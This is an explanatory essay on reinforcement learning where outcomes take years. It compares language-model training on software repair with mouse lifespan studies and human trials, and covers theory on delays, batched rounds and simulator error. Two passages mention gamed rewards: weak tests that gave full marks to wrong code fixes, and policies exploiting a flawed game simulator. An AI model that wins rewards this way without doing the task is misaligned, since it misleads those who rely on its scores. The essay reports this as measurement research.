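# Reinforcement learning where outcomes take years: the cost of waiting and what simulation can replace

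## What reinforcement learning needs, and what makes a domain slow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make high scores more likely. Nobody has to tell it the correct action in advance. Programs learned backgammon and Go this way, and AI companies now use the method to improve language models, mostly on mathematics, programming and office work. In such domains the score usually arrives within seconds or hours. Finding out whether a drug slows ageing or a diet prevents disease may take years, and no learning method can use the result before then.

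### Learning from tests

In *Arctic-SWE*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to fix software bugs. Each task had a description of a bug, a copy of the faulty program, and a set of tests that a correct fix should pass. The model read files, edited code, ran commands and submitted a fix. An automatic grader then ran the tests and scored the attempt 1 if the fix passed and 0 if it did not.

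That score is the reward. The policy is the rule by which the model chooses its next action. In a language model, the network's numerical weights determine the policy by giving each possible next piece of text a probability. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from first action to scored result, and the horizon is the number of decisions in a rollout, here at most 100 turns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes a single step in symbols: at time t the system observes a state S<sub>t</sub>, chooses an action A<sub>t</sub>, and receives a reward R<sub>t+1</sub> and a new state S<sub>t+1</sub>. In the repair tasks, the reward came only at the end of the rollout.

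The model attempted each task eight times, and to calculate the adjustment, the training program subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a value of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update then makes the text of the passing attempts more probable and the text of the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Each update drew on 128 rollouts. After 340 updates, or 43,520 rollouts, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software faults, had risen from 47.4% to 62.0%.

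None of this required a simulator, a computer model that stands in for the real system and returns results for chosen actions, because the tests ran on the actual program. Other training tasks do use stand-ins. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, mention a copy of the Airbnb website in which a model practises finding a cheap flat. A policy may then do better on the copy than on the original, and this difference is the sim-to-real gap.

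### Four quantities and an identity

The calendar time such learning takes depends on four quantities: the outcome latency, the number of outcomes needed before a policy revision is worth making, the number of rollouts that can run in parallel, and the number of serial rounds. Outcome latency is the time between an action and the result by which it is judged. A serial round is one cycle of acting, waiting for results and revising the policy, and the next cannot start until the results are in.

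Between receiving one set of results and starting the next set of rollouts there is also some turnaround: computing the update in the case of a language model, or analysing data, choosing a new treatment and finding new subjects in the case of a trial. If all the rollouts in a round can run at once, then roughly

calendar time = serial rounds × (outcome latency + turnaround).

If a round needs N outcomes but only P can be produced at a time, they have to be produced in batches, and the latency in the formula must be multiplied by N/P, rounded up to a whole number. Raising P lowers this multiplier until it reaches one, after which more capacity does not shorten the round.

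Running attempts in parallel can save a great deal of time, but each round still takes at least as long as one attempt. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 768 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, or 1,024 programs. If each attempt took one minute, running them one after another would take about a year and a half, while running 1,024 at a time would take under thirteen hours. Parallel runs save even more time in a mouse experiment. Following two groups of 159 mice to natural death would take some 700 years one mouse at a time, but about three years in one large colony. A colony of 300,000 would also take about three years, because each mouse would still have to be followed until it died.

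In practice, the rollouts in a round vary in length, and the round lasts as long as the slowest one. In language-model training, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *WAR*, the next stage cannot proceed until every rollout in the batch has finished, so a few long ones leave many machines idle, and adding machines is not enough to fix this. One remedy is to overlap rollouts, starting new ones while old ones are still running. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), where the task was machine-learning engineering, overlapping cut the average training step from 97 minutes to 51, though no individual job finished sooner. The drawback is that some results then come from a policy that the system has already replaced. Liu and colleagues, who also overlapped their rollouts, discarded results more than eight updates old.

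The horizon is separate from latency because it counts decisions, not days. A software repair may involve a hundred decisions in an hour and a half, while a mouse study may involve one decision, the choice of a drug and its dose, followed by three years of waiting. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that sends people exercise suggestions, in which twelve decisions share one weekly outcome and some effects take another week to appear. A long horizon makes it hard to work out which decision deserves credit for an outcome, whereas long latency delays the outcome itself, even if the credit is obvious once it arrives.

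### Three cases over ten years

In one run that Liu and colleagues timed, a full cycle took 454 seconds, with 278 spent waiting for rollouts and 176 updating the model. About 695,000 such cycles fit into ten years. This count is somewhat generous because of the overlap. If every cycle waited for a rollout that used the full 90 minutes allowed, ten years would still fit more than 56,000 cycles. The machine-learning tasks in *Frontis-MA1* take 97 minutes a step without overlap, which allows about 54,000 steps in the same period.

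For mice, the best evidence on timing comes from the Interventions Testing Program, a US government-funded effort that has tested compounds for their effect on lifespan since 2004. In *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development*, Zhavoronkov, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated from the program's records that untreated males live 766 days on average, with a standard deviation of 243 days, so the longest-lived animals survive past three years. The steps before and after monitoring add turnaround time. According to the Jackson Laboratory, one of the three test sites, scientists propose compounds, a committee selects among them, and short pilot studies follow before lifelong monitoring begins. Publication comes at the end. The committee selects three to five proposals once a year, according to the University of Michigan's *Interventions Testing Program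 (ITP)* page. The diabetes drug canagliflozin is a typical case. According to *Canagliflozin extends life span in genetically heterogeneous male but not female mice*, the sites bred the animals during six months of 2016 and gave them the drug from the age of seven months. The results appeared in 2020. Three years of latency and one of turnaround seems a fair estimate.

For a human trial that counts deaths, the table assumes five years of follow-up and one year of turnaround, though many trials need longer. The table includes only complete rounds.

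| Case | Wait for outcomes in each round | Turnaround | Rounds in ten years without turnaround | Rounds in ten years with turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (Liu and colleagues) | 278 seconds | 176 seconds | about 1.1 million | about 695,000 |
| Mouse lifespan study | about 3 years | about 1 year | 3 | 2 |
| Human trial counting deaths | 5 years (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | 2 | 1 |

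Turnaround deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the mouse and human cases, it means one fewer round fits in the decade. Unlike a lifespan, it could be shortened, because it consists largely of paperwork, recruitment and waiting for committees to meet. But even with no turnaround, only two or three rounds would fit. The software run used 800, though the minimum a learner needs is a question for learning theory.

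The mouse programme overlaps its studies, much as the language-model trainers overlap their work. *Genetically heterogeneous mice exhibit a female survival advantage* draws on six studies that began in 2004, 2005, 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2010 and ran until 2013. Zhavoronkov and colleagues count 85 completed lifespan studies and another 31 in progress, and *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports positive effects for about a quarter of the drugs tested. This is quite a productive way to search a list of candidates, but it allows few rounds of feedback, because whoever chose the compounds for 2005 could not know how the mice of 2004 would fare. If each study had built on the finished results of the one before, about five could have been completed in twenty years.

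### Expensive, rare and noisy outcomes

The AI researcher Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how easily AI can be trained on a task depends on how easily its solutions can be checked. He lists speed, the ability to check many solutions at once, and low noise as separate conditions. His example of a slow check is a novel diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to verify. He also argues that progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. That is broadly right, but being physical is not exactly what makes a domain slow.

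A physical robot can learn to walk quickly. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot from about $2,200 worth of parts, and it learned to walk from scratch in roughly an hour, without a simulator. Legs broke, and the experimenters had to stop trials to free the robot from its own cables. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note more generally that real attempts consume time, equipment, energy and often human effort. A richer laboratory can meet these demands by buying more robots and hiring more people. Money does much less to speed up a mouse study. Zhavoronkov and colleagues put the purchase of 500 mice, enough for a two-group study, at between $38,500 and $103,000, before drugs, housing and staff. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of $2,400 in computing costs for every task in a language model's training. At that rate, about forty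 programming tasks cost as much as the mice at the higher price, so a slow experiment can easily cost less than a fast one.

Rare outcomes require more attempts. People who build training tasks told Barber and Denain that they want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, because a model that always fails produces no successes to compare with its failures. A success rate of one in a hundred is only a nuisance when attempts can run in parallel. Deaths in a human trial are both rare and slow to occur, so enrolling more people may remove only part of the wait. Suppose that one participant in a hundred dies each year and that the investigators need 500 deaths. They would wait about five years with 10,000 participants, but only one year with 50,000. The larger trial would then show only the effect of a single year of treatment. If the treatment takes four years to affect the death rate, the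 extra 40,000 people would not reveal that effect any sooner.

Noise also raises the number of outcomes needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² members. A drug that adds 10% to a male mouse's life adds 77 days, against a standard deviation of 243, so the formula gives just under 160 mice per group. Zhavoronkov and colleagues arrive at 159, and at only 41 for a 20% gain. The wait is about the same for both gains. Noise can also affect outcomes that arrive immediately. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that timed programs. Many runs took less than a tenth of a second on machines busy with other work, so repeated measurements of the same code disagreed.

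Repetition averages out this kind of random scatter, but it does not correct a test that measures the wrong thing. When Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 programming tasks, they found 5,351 on which a plausible but wrong repair received full marks, as it would on every repetition. They then strengthened the tests and trained two models on identical tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. By 200 updates, the model trained with the new tests had scored higher than the other did at any point in 350, so better measurement saved at least 150 rounds. At the pace of their timed run, 150 rounds take less than a day, but in a mouse colony, saving even one round would save three or four years.

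Three methods can shorten the wait itself. An early measurement can replace the final outcome. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scored programs by static checks instead of running them, which cut training time by up to half for some models. A simulator can return in minutes what the real system would take years to show, provided the sim-to-real gap is small enough, but when Lupu and colleagues moved simulated walking policies to their robot, the one that had done best in simulation came only sixth. Offline reinforcement learning uses past records, so the system learns from decisions whose outcomes are already known.

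## What learning theory says about the cost of waiting

A mouse colony allows two or three serial rounds in a decade, and whether that is enough depends on what the experimenters need to learn. Learning theory addresses such questions with upper bounds, which show that some algorithm never needs more than a certain number of rollouts or rounds, and lower bounds, which show that every algorithm needs at least a certain number on some problems. Both describe the worst case in a class of problems and usually leave out constant factors. The bounds are stated in rollouts, choices or rounds, so converting them to years also requires the outcome latency.

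### Longer horizons and the number of rollouts

A treatment plan that a doctor reviews every week for ten years has a horizon of about 520 decisions. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for one class of problems, the number of rollouts needed to learn a plan does not have to grow in proportion to its horizon. This contradicts a conjecture that Jiang and Agarwal made in 2018. The problems are tabular, meaning that they have few enough states and actions for the learner to keep a separate record of each. The same rules apply at every step, so the chances that an action taken in a given state leads to each next state don't change over time. The total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and 1 however many steps it has, because otherwise a longer rollout would offer more reward and the comparison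 between short and long horizons would be unfair.

Under these assumptions, the number of rollouts needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon. Doubling the horizon from 520 decisions to 1,040 raises its base-2 logarithm from about 9 to about 10.

The proof relies on reusing records. A rollout of 520 steps yields 520 records of what an action does in a state, and since the rules never change, a record from week 3 applies equally to week 300. With enough records, the learner can piece together a rollout of a policy it has never tried. It looks up what followed the policy's first action in the starting state, moves to the recorded next state, looks up the policy's action there, and so on, using each record only once. It runs a real rollout only when the records would probably run out. Longer rollouts therefore provide more data, although they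 are also harder to plan.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed even the logarithmic dependence on the horizon. Their guarantee is meaningful only after S<sup>8</sup>A<sup>3</sup> rollouts, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. That number doesn't depend on the horizon, but it is 2.7 billion for just 10 states and 3 actions. The algorithm may do far better than its guarantee.

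In biology, the doubtful assumption is that the rules stay the same, because a drug may act differently in a young mouse and an old one. If the rules can change at every step, the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the horizon, and Zhou and colleagues note that some dependence on the horizon is then unavoidable. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for a class of problems with changing rules, in which those changes contribute a factor equal to the horizon. A modeller can restore constant rules by making age part of the state. But a body with 10 possible states in each of 520 weeks then has 5,200 states, and the horizon-free guarantee depends on the eighth power of the number of states.

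Most real problems also have too many states to list, so a practical system must generalise from the states it has seen to others, and the theory for this case is much less encouraging. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (2026) considers a learner that can restart from a fixed spread of states, chosen to cover the states any policy would reach. Even then, the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. A stricter coverage condition reduces the exponent to roughly the square root of the horizon. For a horizon of 100 decisions, ignoring constants, this lowers the number from e<sup>100</sup>, which has 44 digits, to e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000.

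Experiments with actual training methods give yet another result. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They lengthened the horizon artificially by also crediting each label with the rewards for later digits, over a window of up to 256. Since a label has no influence on later digits, the extra rewards only added noise to the update. The variance of this noise grows roughly linearly with the window, and averaging it out takes proportionally more samples. The number of digits needed to reach 99% accuracy was therefore close to a + b × h, where h is the horizon and a and b depend on the model and the target accuracy.

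Hilton and colleagues also fitted a power law relating the best model size to the computing budget. A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient and left the exponent about the same, although undertrained models made the exponent hard to measure at long horizons. This result interests forecasters of AI progress because some of their models include an "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to an AI model helped. It is limited as evidence about research because the next digit never depended on the last label, so the learner had nothing to explore.

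Long horizons do more damage in offline reinforcement learning. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, such as rearranging a set of cubes. They supplied up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest one. Making one method's model up to 35 times larger was not enough either.

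Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors that accumulate along the horizon. Many such methods estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward to expect from there on, partly from the estimated value of the next state, so each estimate inherits the error of the one after it. To test this, they built an artificial combination lock, a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. In the longest chain, updating each estimate from 64 steps ahead instead of one cuts the number of links along which errors can accumulate from 4,096 to 64. The one-step learner had much larger errors than the 64-step learner, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

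The same remedy helped on the robot tasks, and so did splitting the policy into one part that chooses subgoals and another that reaches them. Only a method that combined both kinds of shortening made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

All of this is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result. They proved that a suitable algorithm exists for problems small enough to tabulate, but the approximate methods used in practice may fall far short of it. Park and colleagues cite the theory as a reason to think that the difficulty they found may not be fundamental. Wang and colleagues also count rollouts rather than steps. Each rollout has as many steps as the horizon, so even if the number of rollouts hardly grows, the number of steps grows almost in proportion to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues counted steps and found that the number grew linearly with the horizon,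 but the comparison is loose because their horizon was a setting in the training program, not a feature of the task.

For language-model agents, too, the horizon is partly a design choice. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the number of interactions an agent was allowed per rollout. As the limit increased, success rose and then levelled off, while the computation required kept rising. They therefore set the limit a little above the length of most successful rollouts, which cut the text processed per training step by up to a quarter.

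On a favourable reading of these results, the ten-year treatment plan need not require a huge number of rollouts, but each one would still take ten years.

### What a delay adds to regret

A lifespan study makes one decision per mouse, so its horizon is one and the difficulty lies in the delay. Theorists study such cases as bandit problems, named after slot machines: repeated choices among options with unknown average payoffs. They measure a learner by its regret, the payoff it loses by not choosing the best option every time:

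regret after T choices = T × (average payoff of the best option) − (expected total payoff of the learner's choices).

Suppose drug A works in 60% of patients and drug B in 50%. Giving a patient B instead of A loses a tenth of a success on average, so a doctor who gives B to 200 patients has a regret of 20 successes. When results arrive immediately, good algorithms keep regret over T patients to about log T divided by the gap between the drugs' success rates, because they soon stop choosing B except for occasional checks.

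Now suppose that each result arrives only after the learner has made d further choices. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proved that a fixed delay does not multiply the regret but adds at most a term proportional to d. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) tightened that term to roughly the number of missing results times the average gap between each option and the best one, counting the best option's gap as zero.

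A clinic that treats one patient a day and waits three years for each result makes about 1,095 choices before it sees a result. Until then, it can do no better than divide the patients evenly between A and B, which loses about 55 successes compared with giving everyone the better drug. After that, a three-year-old result arrives every day, and if the drugs have not changed, it is as informative as a new one. The loss from waiting is therefore about 55 successes whether the clinic goes on to treat 10,000 patients or 100,000.

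How long learning takes depends partly on what the algorithm does while it waits for results. The popular algorithm UCB always picks the option that currently looks most promising. When results are delayed, it may keep picking the same option throughout the delay before results show that it was the wrong choice, and then do the same with the next. Successive elimination instead rotates through all the options not yet ruled out. To collect m results on each of K options with a delay of d choices, it needs about Km + d choices, whereas UCB can need K(m + d). With five drugs, 100 results on each and a delay of 1,095 choices, that is 1,595 choices against 5,975. At one patient a day, successive elimination would take about four years and UCB could take about sixteen.

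In these theorems, delay is the number of choices made while waiting for a result, not the time that passes. If the clinic treats ten patients a day instead of one, the latency is still three years, but the delay d is ten times as large and so is the loss. A clinic that treated one patient, waited three years for the result and only then treated the next would have no delay in this sense, but it would need 3,000 years to treat 1,000 patients. If a trial enrols all its subjects before the first result arrives, the results come too late to help any of them. An additive delay term is therefore reassuring for a hospital that will treat patients for decades, but not for a researcher who wants an answer next year.

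The additive result also requires stable payoffs. If payoffs can change arbitrarily over time, the best possible bound contains the square root of the total delay. With a fixed delay, this term grows with the square root of d × T, so the delay would keep adding to the clinic's losses for as long as it operated. A slowly changing patient population presumably falls between these two cases.

Lifespan studies have a further complication, because the length of the wait is itself the outcome. The first results from a colony come from the mice that died young, so a learner that used only those would underestimate every drug. Lancewicki and colleagues show that when delays are random but unrelated to the payoff, the extra term depends on the median delay, so the slowest half of the results hardly matters. When delay and payoff are linked, the learner may have to wait for almost all the results.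 If the two best options differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their upper bound uses the time by which 97.5% of results have arrived. Researchers can do better in practice, because a mouse that is still alive after two years already provides information, which standard survival statistics use. The theorem's model excludes this kind of inference because the learner can't see when each choice was made.

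### How few serial rounds can suffice

In the same bandit model, suppose the learner must divide T subjects into groups and can use a group's results only when all of them are in. Each group, called a batch, is one serial round. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that about log log T rounds are both necessary and sufficient to match, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret of a learner that sees every result before its next choice.

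For 1,000 subjects, the base-2 logarithm is just under 10, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 3.3, which suggests three or four rounds. If each round is a three-year mouse study, the rounds take nine to twelve years in total, or twelve to sixteen with a year of turnaround per round. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula ignores constants and would give just under 2 rounds with natural logarithms.

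With M rounds, worst-case regret grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2<sup>1−M</sup>), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of options. Each added round lowers this exponent by less than the one before.

| Serial rounds | Power of T | Value for T = 1,000 | Years, at three years a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 100 | 6 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 52 | 9 |
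| 4 | 8/15 | 40 | 12 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 35 | 15 |
| 1,000 (one subject at a time) | 1/2 | 32 | 3,000 |

The second round brings most of the gain, and rounds after the fourth add little. More subjects hardly change this, since squaring their number T, from a thousand to a million, adds only one to log log T.

The algorithm behind the result is a version of successive elimination. In each round before the last, it gives every remaining option the same number of subjects, then drops the options that are doing clearly worse. The last round uses only the option with the best average. Each round is larger than the one before, so with 1,000 subjects and three rounds, the sizes are about 52, 321 and 627. Gao, Han and colleagues proved that adjusting these sizes during the experiment brings essentially no advantage, so the learner can fix them in advance.

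The constants matter a good deal at this scale. The algorithm drops an option only when it trails by √(12 × ln(TK)/n) standard deviations, where K is the number of options and n the number of results on each. This threshold is far more cautious than a typical case needs, because the guarantee has to hold in every case. With two options, each has about 186 results after the second round, and the threshold is 0.7 standard deviations. For the lifespan of male mice, that is about 170 days, more than twice the 77 days that a drug with a 10% effect would add. The algorithm would therefore keep both options, although it would almost certainly give the last round to the better one.

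A stricter standard requires more rounds. Worst-case regret is dominated by options that differ so little they are hard to tell apart. When one option is clearly better, a learner that gets each result immediately can switch to it after a few subjects, while a batched learner has already assigned a whole group. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret in such cases exceeds the fully sequential learner's by a factor of about T<sup>1/B</sup>, where T is the number of subjects and B is the number of rounds. For 1,000 subjects, the factor is 10 with three rounds and 2 with ten. Matching the sequential learner to within a constant takes about log T rounds, which here means ten mouse studies, or thirty years. According to *Batched bandit problems* (2015), clinical practice often uses far fewer rounds than log T.

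Regret may also be the wrong measure for a laboratory. It adds up the losses from giving subjects inferior options, which makes more sense in a hospital than in a mouse colony whose purpose is to find the best drug. If experimenters already have a full list of candidates, they can test them all in one large round. Testing twenty drugs and a control, with 160 mice per group, would take 3,360 mice and three years. More rounds would save mice, because the experimenters could drop poor candidates early. Multiple rounds are necessary only when the results of one determine what is worth trying in the next.

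That is the situation in problems with a long horizon, and there the lower bounds are much harsher. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many times a learner must put a new policy into use, collecting a large group of rollouts each time, before it finds a nearly optimal one. They assumed that d known features of each state and action determine, by a linear formula, both the reward and the chances of each next state. The size of each group may be large, but only polynomially so, which excludes groups that grow exponentially with the horizon. In the worst case, the number of rounds is then at least about

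H / log<sub>d</sub>(N × H),

where H is the horizon and N the number of rollouts in each round, again leaving out constants.

A learner cannot explore later states until it has learned how to get through the earlier ones. Suppose a treatment has many stages, each with two options, only one of which keeps the patient in the programme. With 1,000 patients, a doctor who doesn't know which options are right can try every sequence of ten choices about once, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Perhaps one patient gets through all ten stages, and probably none reaches the fifteenth. The next round of patients can follow the choices that worked in the first and get about ten stages further. Huang and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which patients refuse to continue after an ineffective stage, leaving too few to study the next one.

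With 10 features, a horizon of 100 decisions and 1,000 rollouts per round, the formula gives 20 rounds. With a million rollouts per round, it gives between 12 and 13, so a thousandfold increase in rollouts saves less than half the rounds. If each rollout took three years, 20 rounds would take 60 years. The early rounds could stop sooner, because they explore only the early stages of a rollout. If the first round ran for a twentieth of the full three years, the second for two twentieths and so on, the total would be about 31 years.

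This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that a long horizon requires almost no extra rollouts, because their theorem allows the learner to revise its policy after every rollout. A long horizon can therefore require many rounds of revision even when it adds few rollouts. Huang and colleagues also show that the problem can remain when the rules never change, because some states may be out of reach at the start. In the video game Breakout, for example, a player who has just begun cannot see what the screen looks like with most of the bricks gone.

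Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combined the two kinds of result for tabular problems in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that about H + log log K rounds are enough for near-optimal regret over K rollouts, and that at least about H/log<sub>A</sub>K + log log K are necessary, where H is the horizon and A is the number of actions. When the horizon is one, the log log K term dominates and the bounds reduce to the bandit result. When the horizon is long, exploring the stages takes up most of the rounds.

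*Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) presents an algorithm that explores one stage per round and needs only H rounds, close to the lower bound of Huang and colleagues. However, it may need about d<sup>2</sup>H<sup>5</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> rollouts, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward. With 10 features (d), a horizon (H) of 10 and a shortfall of one-tenth of the maximum reward, that is ten million rollouts, ignoring constant factors. An AI company could run that many attempts at a programming task, but no clinical trial could enrol that many patients.

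Better measurement would not necessarily remove the need for rounds either. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) studies a learner that sees the exact probabilities behind every observation, as if it had repeated each one infinitely often. In problems without a fixed end, where the value of each state and action is a linear combination of d features, the number of rounds this learner needs still grows at least as fast as log log d. That minimum grows very slowly, but it shows that some of the need for rounds comes from not knowing where to look, which repeating observations cannot fix.

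### From worst cases to real biology

A lower bound needs only one hard problem in the class, and the problems theorists construct for this purpose tend to resemble the combination lock, which gives no reward for a sequence that is only nearly right. Biological problems are often easier. A dose that is slightly too low usually works slightly less well, so even a poor first trial can help researchers design a better second one. But a therapy might also depend on several steps in the right order, with no visible benefit until all are in place. The theorems don't establish which case applies to ageing or diet.

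*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a survey, notes that results in real applications are often far better than worst-case bounds suggest. For example, driving on a motorway and driving on a city street can be modelled with the same states and actions, but the motorway is far more predictable. The survey describes newer bounds that depend on the particular problem, mainly on how random its outcomes are and how well the data cover the choices of a good policy. For an untested treatment, these quantities are unknown, and estimating them requires some of the same experiments that the bounds are meant to help plan.

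Experimenters can also avoid part of the sequential problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fewer rounds may be enough if the starting states already cover the important later ones. Research on ageing can arrange this to some extent, because a trial of a drug for 80-year-olds can recruit 80-year-olds instead of waiting for 40-year-olds to reach that age. But it cannot recruit 80-year-olds who have taken a new drug since they were 40, so the effects of long treatment can be observed only after people have taken the drug for years.

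In other respects, biology is harder than the models. The theorems assume that the list of actions is given, but much of drug research is the search for compounds worth adding to that list. Most of the theorems also assume that the learner can observe the full state at every step, and no blood test can measure the full state of a human body.

Finally, the learner in these theorems starts with almost no knowledge of its particular problem. A biologist who knows which pathway a drug blocks can rule out many experiments without running them, and a sufficiently accurate simulator could rule out many more. Each option ruled out this way may save a serial round, if the knowledge used to exclude it is correct.

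## How simulator errors grow, and what a simulator cannot know

A program can learn Go in a perfect simulator because the rules fully describe how the game works and a computer can apply them exactly, but nobody has such rules for the human body. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes as a core assumption that perfect simulators of real-world problems are prohibitively expensive to build. How useful an imperfect simulator is depends on how fast its errors grow over a rollout and whether the data behind it contain the information needed to answer the question.

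### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, is the standard result on how simulator errors grow. It limits the gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real system. Value here means the total reward over H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the maximum is H. The transition error, e, is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state at any step. If a patient's real chance of relapsing this week is 2.0% and the simulator uses 1.9%, e is 0.001.

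Now apply the same policy to a real patient and a simulated one who start in the same state. At each step, reality and the simulator agree on at least 1 − e of the probability, so a statistician can pair the two runs in such a way that they part with a chance of at most e. After t steps, the chance that they have parted is at most t × e. Until they part they earn the same reward, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most t × e, and adding up all the steps gives

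error in value ≤ e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = e × H(H − 1)/2, or about e × H²/2.

With e = 0.001, this is at most 5% of the maximum value at H = 100, and 50% at H = 1,000.

The sum overestimates the possible error in long rollouts, because two runs that have already diverged cannot diverge again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects for this and gives H − (1 − (1 − e)<sup>H</sup>)/e, the smallest bound that holds in every case. The table gives both bounds for e = 0.001, including at H = 520, the number of steps in a ten-year treatment plan with weekly reviews.

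| Steps (H) | Simple bound, as a share of the maximum value | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 520 | 26% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 100% | 90% |

Lobel and Parr's worst case has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives no reward and has no exit. For a medical version, suppose a drug causes a fatal stroke in one patient in a thousand each week, and the simulator leaves this out. After 520 weeks, about 41% of the real patients would have died of a stroke, but none of the simulated ones.

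Most errors do less damage. If the simulator leaves out a two-week cold rather than a fatal stroke, only about two patients in a thousand differ from the simulation at any time, and the error stays near 0.2% however long the rollout. Errors can also cancel if the simulator is too optimistic about some states and too pessimistic about others. Errors matter only in states that the policy reaches. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the lemma that makes this explicit. Errors in the reward don't compound. Scoring every week 0.001 too high raises the total by 0.1% of the maximum at any horizon.

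H in the lemma is the number of steps the simulator takes, which can be far larger than the number of decisions. A simulator that predicted 20-year survival directly from the treatment would take one step, so errors could not accumulate, but fitting it would require 20-year data.

### Why the chosen policy is usually overrated

The lemma's bound applies to a single policy, but a learner compares many and picks the one that scores best in the simulator. This favours policies whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 policies are all really worth 50 points, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The best-scoring policy will get about 66, and the extra 16 points are all error. The top score would be about 58 with ten policies and about 74 with a million, so comparing more policies in the simulator makes the top score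 more misleading.

Lobel and Parr show that the loss from optimising in a simulator is at most twice the maximum error for a single policy, or nearly 10% of the maximum value in the 100-step example. The factor of two arises because, in the worst case, the simulator underestimates the value of the best policy and overestimates that of the chosen one, each by the maximum error.

Researchers call this problem model exploitation. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained policies inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. One version of the model produced no fireballs, so policies trained in it usually got a perfect score of 2,100. In the real game, those policies did worse than one that acted at random.

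*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a slightly wrong simulator will generally rank some policies in the wrong order, if the policies can vary the probability of each action continuously. Consider a small change to a policy that raises its value in the simulator. If every such change also helps in reality, the two rankings are identical. If one of them hurts in reality, the simulator misranks the policies before and after that change. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem. However, the misranked policies may differ very little in value. A transition error of 0.001 allows reversals of at most about 1% of the maximum value for a planner that looks about ten steps ahead, and about 10% for one that looks a hundred steps ahead.

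This is why practitioners keep simulated rollouts short, often under ten steps when the simulator is a learned model, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Short rollouts can work well. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the returns that a learned model predicted for a simulated swinging robot stayed close to the actual returns, probably because the planner looked only a few steps ahead and made a new plan at every step. A doctor can also revise a plan every week. But a planner that looks only ten weeks ahead needs a way to judge the patient's condition in week ten, and whether that condition is good or bad depends mostly on what happens over the following decades.

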